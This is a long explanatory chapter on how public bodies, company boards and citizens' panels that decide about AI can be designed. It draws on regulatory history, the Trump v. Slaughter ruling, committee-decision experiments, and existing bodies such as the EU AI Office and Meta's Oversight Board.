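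## Designing public bodies that decide about AI

A government can bind every AI developer in its territory, while a company's safety committee can stop only that company's models. But government officials usually know less about a model than the people who built it, and politicians may press them to go faster or slower. A legislature that creates a body to decide about AI can give the power to a single official, a commission whose members vote, or an official who first hears from a committee of experts.

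### One official, a commission or expert advisers

A single official can act fastest, and the public knows whom to blame, but the speed is of little use if the official waits for certainty. The acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without a vote, and did so on 13 March 2019, three days after the model's second crash. China had grounded its fleet two days earlier, and most other large countries had also acted before the United States. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts had estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

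A commission makes it harder for one bad appointment to decide the outcome. Its members can come from different fields and parties, and their terms can end in different years. But it is slower than a single administrator, and sometimes it can't act at all. From February to August 2017, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had too few members to hold a valid vote, so it could not approve major gas pipelines.

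Expert advisers can include scientists who would never take a full-time government job. But an official can ignore their advice or stop asking for it, and the advisers cannot act on their own.

Whatever form the body takes, somebody has to protect the people who bring unwelcome news. In 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration gave the application for thalidomide to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and withheld approval for more than a year, while the manufacturer complained to her superiors, who did not overrule or replace her. She is famous because thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, so her case doesn't prove that lone reviewers are usually right. But her judgement kept the drug from being approved only because her superiors didn't give in to the manufacturer.

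| Form | Speed | Accountability | Expertise | Protection from political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single official | Hours, if the official is willing | One person answers for the decision | Depends on one appointment and the staff | Weak if a president or minister can dismiss the official at will |
| Commission | Days or weeks, and nothing without a quorum | Members' votes are on record, but they share the blame | Can cover several fields | Staggered terms and party limits help if members are hard to dismiss |
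| Advisory committee | Waits for someone to call a meeting | Another person makes the decision | Usually the deepest | Officials can replace members or stop consulting them |

### Who can dismiss a commissioner

In the United States, commissions used to have better protection from political pressure than single officials. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, in 1914. Its five members serve staggered seven-year terms, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, and no more than three can belong to the same party. With terms of that length, a president would normally fill about three of the five seats in four years. The president could dismiss a commissioner early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

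On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction by six votes to three, overruling a precedent from 1935. Donald Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and his administration argued that the restriction was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding regulations, judges cases and sues companies. The Court had already ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but as Accounting Today points out, that ruling did not settle whether the same applied to members of commissions.

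The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept its protection in a separate case decided the same day. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the majority did not consider the Federal Reserve's powers executive, and stressed a national tradition of shielding central banks from political interference. The National Constitution Center describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow, because it was based on the administration's failure to let the governor it dismissed argue her case. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

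A federal commission that licensed AI models or fined developers would almost certainly exercise executive power as the Court understands it, so Congress could not protect its members from dismissal. A body that only tested models and published the results might be different, but the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. The ruling does not apply to state governments, which could still protect the members of their own AI commissions.

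The democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can fairly punish a president for an agency's mistakes only if the president controls the agency. But a president who wants an announcement before an election may press a regulator to approve a model early.

Congress can still limit a president's control through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority on commissions where neither party can hold more than a bare majority of seats. If an AI commission has five members, at most three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to license a model, at least one vote must come from outside that party. The president could respond by dismissing the other two members and leaving their seats empty. The remaining three still couldn't license a model if the law required four votes, but they could if it required four fifths of the votes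 cast.

A commission that cannot make decisions prevents unsafe releases only if developers need its permission. If the law allows every release that the commission does not vote to stop, a president who dislikes regulation can disable the commission by dismissing enough members to break the quorum.

The best-known evidence for protecting officials from political pressure comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and found lower inflation where the central bank was more independent, with no clear reduction in growth. Voters who hate inflation may be more likely to support an independent bank, so independence may explain only part of the difference. An AI regulator would also be harder to hold to account than a central bank, which can be judged on monthly inflation figures.

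### Groups and individuals setting interest rates

Researchers have also used central banking to test whether a group decides better than one person. After serving as vice-chair of the Federal Reserve's board, Alan Blinder thought its interest-rate committee was slow to change course. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that impression by having students, mostly from Princeton, make the same kind of decision alone and in groups of five.

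In the first experiment, the students drew coloured balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the students had to say which. They scored

40 + 60 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − *L*,

where *L* is the number of draws between the change and their answer. Waiting produced more evidence but cost a point per draw, much as a regulator who waits for another test delays a response. Groups scored 86.8 on average and individuals 83.7. Individuals named the wrong colour 15.7 per cent of the time and groups 10.7 per cent.

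The second experiment used a simulated economy. Government spending shifted at a random moment, and the students had to detect the shift despite random noise and move interest rates to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. Groups scored 88.3 and individuals 85.3. Individuals made their first rate change in the wrong direction 15.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for groups. Requiring unanimity made almost no difference to the scores, because once three or four members agreed, the others usually went along with them.

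In Blinder and Morgan's experiments, groups did not need significantly more information than individuals before they acted. Blinder and Morgan measured this in draws and simulated quarters, not minutes, and they were sure that the groups in the urn experiment took more time. The amount of information needed is the better measure for a decision on whether to license a model next month, but time matters more when a model is attacking a hospital's computers.

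In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), economists at the Bank of England, describe a similar experiment with 170 students from the London School of Economics. The students formed 34 committees of five, each of which set the interest rate at the median of its members' votes. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals averaged 41. Part of that gap came from practice, because half of the individual rounds took place before anyone had played in a committee. Individuals averaged 51 in the final rounds they played alone, so about 17 points is a fairer estimate of the committees' advantage.

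Some of the gain came from outvoting members who played badly. But the median player in each group, judged by the final individual rounds, scored about 13 points less than the committees, so members also seem to have learned from one another's choices. They didn't need to talk to do this, since committees that could discuss their votes scored 67 and those that could only see one another's votes scored 69, a difference too small to be meaningful.

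These results support giving routine decisions to a commission, mainly to guard against a single official with poor judgement. They are weaker evidence about discussion, because the students in each group all saw the same figures and quickly learned from their score whether they had been right. Members of an AI commission would have different information and would not learn so quickly whether their decisions were right.

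### Publishing what members say

Open records let the public judge commissioners, but people may speak differently if they know strangers will read their words. The Federal Reserve accidentally created an unusually good test of this. Staff recorded the meetings of its interest-rate committee to help write the minutes, and members believed that nobody kept the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts for years. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts five years after each meeting.

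Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said before and after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. After the change, in the part of the meeting where they debated policy, each member made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but used 30 per cent more words and 45 per cent more numbers. Members seem to have begun reading out prepared remarks instead of arguing.

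Staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy also changed. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who were newer to the Federal Reserve with more experienced ones. The newer members had more reason to worry about their reputations, so publication should have affected them most. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, they cited more figures and covered more topics than before, compared with experienced members. In the policy debate that followed, they spoke up less often and used less dissenting language. Publication seems to have made them better prepared and more timid. Their choice of topics also influenced colleagues more after publication began, which suggests that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the timidity.

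*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It estimates that publication reduced dissent on average but made a correct recommendation more likely overall, because members hid their policy biases to look competent. Secrecy did better during booms. Nobody can observe which recommendations were correct, so these estimates depend on a model that sorts the economy into booms and recessions and infers the right policy from how members voted.

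For an AI commission, this favours publishing each member's vote and written reasons immediately, and the full transcript some years later. It also favours asking members to circulate their analysis before the meeting, since publication seems to improve prepared work and discourage improvised questions.

### How American drug advisers vote

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. The agency worried that they were influencing each other, perhaps without noticing, so in 2008 it issued guidance telling committees to vote simultaneously. Members now usually vote by pressing a button, and then each explains their vote for the record.

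In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord found evidence in the committees' votes that, under the old system, some members were swayed by the votes they had just heard. The new procedure makes that impossible, but members still listen to each other for hours before voting and can follow a respected colleague's opinion. This is hard to detect from the votes, because experts who read the same strong evidence will agree anyway. If ten members each independently have a 95 per cent chance of voting yes, the vote will be unanimous about 60 per cent of the time.

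The FDA is free to reject its advisers' recommendations. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied its decisions from 2010 to 2021 and found that it approved 97 per cent of the drugs that received a favourable vote and a third of those that received an unfavourable one. In November 2020, ten of 11 advisers voted that the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was not good enough evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency approved the drug the next year by a route that relied on a different measure, and three of the advisers resigned. The agency can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. It held 50 advisory committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

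Advisers can have interests of their own. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of drug advisory committees and found that those with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted in its favour about 63 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 52 per cent for the average member. Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so the money may not have changed anyone's vote. Either way, a government should not fill an AI panel with consultants to one developer. This is harder to avoid in AI than in medicine because many of the best-qualified people have worked for one of a handful of companies.

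### The public bodies that now decide about AI

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

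Two other bodies advise the AI Office. The AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states. The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI companies. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Office then informs the Board and decides whether to investigate.

The panel is in a better position than American drug advisers because it can raise a danger without waiting for a question. But the response can be slow. After an alert, the Office may request information, consult the Board, evaluate the model and talk to the company before anyone orders a restriction, and the law sets no deadline for these steps. The EU could require the Office to answer each alert in writing within, say, ten days. The Office is also not independent of politics, since the 27 commissioners who lead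 the Commission are political appointees and may be weighing a trade dispute with the country where the model was made.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has strong technical staff and tests models before release when companies let it. It has no legal power to demand access or stop a launch, so its influence depends on companies wanting its help and ministers listening to it.

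The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Paul Christiano advises, is in a similar position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and tests models under voluntary agreements. It can tell a company or another agency that a model is dangerous but cannot block the model.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government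 should play in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

The Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how they could respond better under existing powers, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports. This could be its most useful work, since officials cannot respond to incidents they don't know about. But the announcement gave the Force no authority over companies, and El Cronista notes that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", so the Force has a mandate to keep the country ahead as well as to examine the dangers of AI.

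Some of its members have real powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can investigate and sue companies that deceive consumers, about product safety for example. Since *Slaughter*, however, the president can dismiss him and every other commissioner at will, so the FTC can no longer check the White House if they disagree about an AI company.

| Body | Who decides | Who advises | By what vote | Can it stop a release? |
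|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The AI Board and the scientific panel | A majority of the 27 commissioners, unless they delegate the decision | Not beforehand. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU AI Board | Its members, on their own advice only | It advises the Commission and member states | One vote per country, with two thirds needed to adopt its rules of procedure | No |
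| EU scientific panel | Its members, on whether to send an alert | It advises the AI Office | The Commission's implementing rules govern alerts | No, but an alert can lead to an investigation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, on policy | It advises them and the companies | None | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department, on policy | It advises agencies and companies | None | No |
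| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Clayton and the other members | None announced | It has no stated power to |

None of these arrangements combines the strengths of the three forms. To combine them, a country could let one named official halt a model for 14 days. An expert panel would publish its advice, and a commission would then have to vote on whether to extend the halt and respond to the advice in writing. If the commission could not assemble a quorum in time, the halt would continue for one further fixed period and the case would go to the legislature, so that neither side could win by emptying a few seats.

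### Voting among states

No national body can stop a company from training a model abroad if the company keeps it out of that country's market, so some proposals would have governments decide together. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) surveys the voting rules of existing organisations. It is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking, but the main pattern it describes is plausible. States readily join an organisation that decides by unanimity, because nobody can outvote them, but such an organisation struggles to make decisions. Majority voting makes decisions easier but gives powerful states a reason to stay out. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted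 votes.

The EU's double majority is a compromise between giving each state an equal vote and weighting votes by population. When ministers from the 27 member states vote on most laws, a proposal needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of them), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. States with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a proposal only if there are at least four of them.

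This rule mattered to the EU's own AI law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general models. Together they have about 46.9 per cent of the EU's population, well over the 35 per cent needed to block a law, but a block based on population also needs at least four states. If only those three had voted against the law, it would have passed with the support of governments representing 53 per cent of the population. A fourth opponent, even Luxembourg with 0.15 per cent, would have defeated it. In the end, all 27 governments supported the law. Any 13 states can also block a law, because that leaves only 14 in favour, one too few to pass it. Small states could do this on their own, as the 13 smallest have less than 10 per cent of the population between them.

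Under weighted voting, the weights and the threshold together determine who has a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend largely on the size of its economy, and the most important changes need 85 per cent of the total vote. The United States has a little over 16 per cent, so it is the only country that can block these changes alone. Japan, China and Germany have about 17.5 per cent combined, so they could also block a change if they voted together.

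| Rule | Example | What it would mean for an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | NATO | Any member could veto a restriction, including the country whose company caused the danger |
| Majority, one vote per state | UN General Assembly | States with no AI industry could outvote the United States and China, which would probably refuse to join |
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | If votes followed computing power, the United States could probably block any decision that needed 85 per cent |
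| Double majority | EU law-making | Neither a few large states nor many small ones could impose a decision alone |
| Vetoes for some members | UN Security Council, where nine of 15 must agree and none of five permanent members may object | The United States and China could each protect their own companies |

These consequences depend on what members are voting about. The table assumes that a vote imposes a restriction. If states had to approve each training run above an agreed size, China and the United States could each use a veto to stop the other's companies from training a model, which neither government would be likely to accept. A more realistic agreement might let inspectors order a short pause when they find a breach of rules that every member has already accepted, and let a large majority of states cancel the pause. Since 1995, World Trade Organization rulings have similarly taken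 effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them.

An agreement can also use one rule to establish the facts and another to decide on penalties. In February 2006, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council over its nuclear programme. Under a unanimity rule, Iran's three supporters could have prevented the report. The Security Council's permanent members could still veto sanctions, but they knew the inspectors' findings were public. Under similar rules, the body overseeing an AI agreement could publish a finding that a company had trained a forbidden model even if the company's government blocked any punishment.

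Voting thresholds can also change over time. Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, at first needed American votes plus another 12.5 per cent for important decisions, so at least some Europeans had to agree. According to Forethought, if a decision stalled for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the Americans no longer needed any European support. This prevented deadlock by favouring the strongest member. An AI agreement could instead use a changing threshold to favour caution, by letting a third of members impose a 30-day pause but requiring two thirds to extend it.

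The rule for appointing people deserves as much attention as the rule for making decisions. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges need the consent of every member to take office. The United States refused to agree to new ones, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. The appeal court now has no judges, so a government that loses a trade dispute can leave it unresolved by appealing. If an AI agreement gave every member a veto over the choice of inspectors, one government could prevent pauses by blocking appointments, without having to vote against a pause.

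## Adding outside boards and citizens' panels

A company or government can also consult outsiders. Members of an outside body may know things the directors don't, such as how police officers use a weapon in practice, and they may object more freely because their careers don't depend on a product launch. An outside body can also give a say to the public, who bear many of a technology's risks without choosing them. But a company gets much of the credit when it announces such a body, before anyone knows whether it will change any decisions.

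### Questions to settle before appointing anyone

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses "ethics board" for any group meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. It covers the board's responsibilities, legal form, membership and resources, as well as how the board makes decisions and whether they are binding.

The board's legal form affects most of the other answers. A board of employees can get information more easily, but management can disband it. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence if the company breaks it is having to pay damages. If a release is worth $2 billion and the damages are $50 million, the company can afford to ignore the board.

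Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members of an external board, and that the board should then choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions. It should also pay the board through an intermediary, such as a trust that it funds several years ahead, so that it can't threaten the board's budget after an unwelcome ruling. It is harder to make sure the board gets the information it needs, because it sees only what is public and what the company shares, and managers can hide an important fact in a long document.

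They regard an ethics board as an extra layer of protection that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere. Like internal auditors, it could also make other teams less careful.

### Google's council and Axon's board

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI. Google planned to hold four meetings a year and publish a summary of the discussions. Many employees objected to the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The appointment of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also drew objections. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council in protest, and Google closed it about a week after announcing it.

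Schuett and colleagues take this as a warning to choose the first members carefully. Better choices might have saved the council but would not have given it any power, because Google had not promised to follow its advice.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of 11 people that held two official meetings a year. In June 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid wide criticism. Resigning in public is probably the most powerful action members of an advisory board can take, but they can take it only once. Axon later set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

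### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. It began work in 2020, and its members include academics, journalists and campaigners. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust pays for a separate company that contracts with the members. Members decide by a majority of those present.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews selected appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Its rulings on those posts are binding, but its recommendations for changing the rules are not, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. The Board has also begun to review how Meta disables accounts (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It cannot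 stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

Meta can also make large changes without asking the Board. In January 2025, it announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, and the Board later complained that Meta had acted hastily. That November, Meta asked the Board for advice on using the notes in other countries. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board recommended excluding or being very cautious about repressive regimes, war zones and countries with major elections ahead, but did not tell Meta to halt the expansion. In October, the Oversight Board (2026) addressed elections again in a public statement prompted partly by Meta's conduct in Brazil.

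Published figures can overstate how much of the Oversight Board's advice Meta has followed. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021, and gives 74 per cent as the share that Meta has carried out, is still carrying out or says it was already following. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80 per cent of 326, but this includes recommendations that Meta has only promised to explore. Of the 89 recommendations listed in Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta had completed 21 (24 per cent), 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects, and it planned no further updates on two. That list understates the total completed, because it seems to leave out recommendations that Meta finished earlier.

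Still, some of the Oversight Board's advice changed rules that affect billions of people. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after the Board recommended it. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it counts a recommendation as implemented only after Meta provides proof. Any similar body should do the same.

The Board's future depends on Meta's funding. In 2026, Meta considered abandoning it, then allocated $13 million to keep it running through at least 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. Schuett and colleagues gave its annual budget as $20 million, so the Board will have to shrink unless the trust has substantial savings. Paying several years ahead protects a board from retaliation over a single ruling, but the company can still stop funding it later if it loses interest.

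### How citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls work

An ethics board is made up of prominent people, whereas a citizens' assembly is meant to represent the whole population. The organisers invite people at random, then choose among the volunteers so that the group matches the country in age, sex, region and education. Members read a briefing that people on different sides have checked for balance, and question experts who disagree. They discuss the subject in small groups, where a moderator makes sure everyone gets a turn, and finally vote on recommendations. A deliberative poll follows similar steps, but the organisers ask each person the same questions before and after the discussions and don't require a joint recommendation. A control group that answers both surveys but skips the discussions helps to show whether the event changed people's minds.

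Participants usually learn something. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) found that people at Britain's first deliberative poll, on crime, knew more about the subject afterwards and often changed their views. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in discussion, and Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. In the Colorado experiment on group polarisation, by contrast, people with similar politics talked among themselves and became more extreme. Mixed groups and balanced briefings probably explain some of the difference. But James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, worked on both of the favourable studies. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of the wider research on citizens' assemblies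 as mixed, with evidence that assemblies can bring opinions together or push them apart, and can lead to better or worse decisions.

The effect of a citizens' panel on policy depends heavily on what the government has promised. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair in 2016, and the government had to respond in parliament to each recommendation. On abortion, 64 per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing it regardless of the reason. In a 2018 referendum, about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The members later gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

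*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from public consultations in Spain. Local governments were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, had political support and did not challenge existing policy. A panel may therefore look most influential when it proposes what officials already wanted.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023, the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what the public would put in one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127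 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant and offensive statements, leaving 275.

To decide which statements to use, they sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the estimated shares of the groups that agreed:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

The cut-off was a score of about 0.72. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one like a statement, over three quarters of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule.

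That description is partly fair, because the formula protects a minority only if it is large and united enough to form its own group. The participants also voted without discussing anything, so the process was more like a survey than an assembly.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. They had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) still described whether models trained this way do so as an open question.

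The project had a small effect on Claude 3, as Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from it to the model's constitution in 2024. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. In August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge model answers, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some of those rules.

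Meta has run larger events with more discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Over a weekend, participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether a bot should reveal that it is one. Software ran the small groups, queuing speakers and prompting quiet members. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose afterwards in all four countries, including from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States and from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain.

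The participants were not a simple random sample. The polling firm interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and only a third of them were interested. In the United States, 68 per cent of participants had some higher education. Weighting the results can correct for education and age, but not for an interest in AI that the survey didn't measure.

Meta published the results so that other companies and researchers could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). But it told Democracy Technologies that it was still working out how best to use such input in its decisions. A forum on AI agents followed in October 2024, with 887 people in five countries. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in another, with 503 people from India and the United States. Participants were wary of letting agents handle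 medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents these findings but does not link them to any product change. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

### An AI mediator

Assemblies are expensive, and only small groups can hold a real discussion. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether a language model could do some of a mediator's work. Participants in groups of about five privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner through a simulated election. Members then ranked the best drafts, criticised the winner in writing and received a revised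 version.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants with brief training and a cash incentive, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional. Discussion through the system also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Views did not converge in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. People's views moved in a similar way when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the method of discussion may matter more than whether a machine writes the statements.

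The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. This virtual assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and no public body had agreed to act on its conclusions. A critique in Communications of the ACM objects that the study measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* raises the more practical problem that the system may predict preferences less accurately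 for people who write in non-standard English. A group can also agree on a false statement, which is a further difficulty in using this method for decisions about AI.

### Do panels give companies legitimacy without giving up power?

A company can choose the question, pay for the event, publish the results and then do what it had already planned. The public may believe it was consulted, and legislators may feel less need to act. Meta's forums are open to this objection because Meta asked participants how chatbots should behave, but not whether it should release a powerful model or how much risk of disaster it should accept.

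| Body | Power over the company | Duty to answer | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | None | None announced | None |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on posts, advisory on rules | Meta answers every recommendation publicly | Labels on AI content, among other changes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | None | None | One principle for Claude 3 |
| Meta's forums | None | None | No product change that Meta has identified |

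A common reply is that a panel gains some power if the company must answer it in public. A few cases offer some support for this. Meta has to give reasons when it rejects the Oversight Board's advice, and journalists can check later whether Meta kept its promises. Ireland's government had a similar duty to respond to its citizens' assembly, which led to a referendum. But Irish politicians may have wanted a way to settle a dispute they had avoided for years. A duty to answer lets the public see when a company follows only the advice it likes, but doesn't prevent this, and it won't influence a company that doesn't mind looking bad.

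The duty would be stronger if it came with a deadline, such as 60 days, and required the company to accept or reject each recommendation separately. It could also require the board of directors to vote on every rejection and publish its reasons. Someone outside the company should then check whether it has carried out the recommendations it accepted. A legislature could require all this of the largest developers, which would also stop them from escaping the duty by closing their panels.

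### Which decisions to give them

Citizens' panels are best suited to questions about values that expertise doesn't settle. One such question is how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to refuse a safe one. This ratio helps to determine how many votes a safety committee should require, and directors have no special authority to choose it for everyone else. A panel of 150 people could hear how a delay would harm patients or businesses and what an accident might do, then recommend a range. Even with perfect random selection, the margin of error on a 50 per cent result would be about 8 percentage points, so a narrow vote should not be treated as clear evidence of what the public wants.

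Testers should determine whether a model can break into a power company's network. A panel can decide how much evidence it would want before accepting the risk, but it shouldn't vote on what the evidence shows.

Panels are also too slow for emergencies. The Irish assembly spent five weekends over several months on abortion, whereas an engineer may need to halt a model within minutes. If hundreds of people examine a security weakness, there is a serious chance that somebody will leak it. A small outside board bound by confidentiality agreements could review such a case, preferably after the danger has passed. Citizens can still influence these decisions by helping to set the rules beforehand, for example by recommending which services a company should keep running when it shuts down a model.

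## Checking whether the structure works

A company that has adopted careful rules for its board, votes and meetings still needs to check whether they change any decisions. The absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the rules work. An observer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that a company's risk of causing one is below 1 per cent a year (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), and the company's models and directors would change many times in that period.

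Companies also tend to keep refusals secret. In 2025, Zico Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever halted a release. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, cites this testimony as encouraging but notes that outsiders still lack details about when and why the committee acted.

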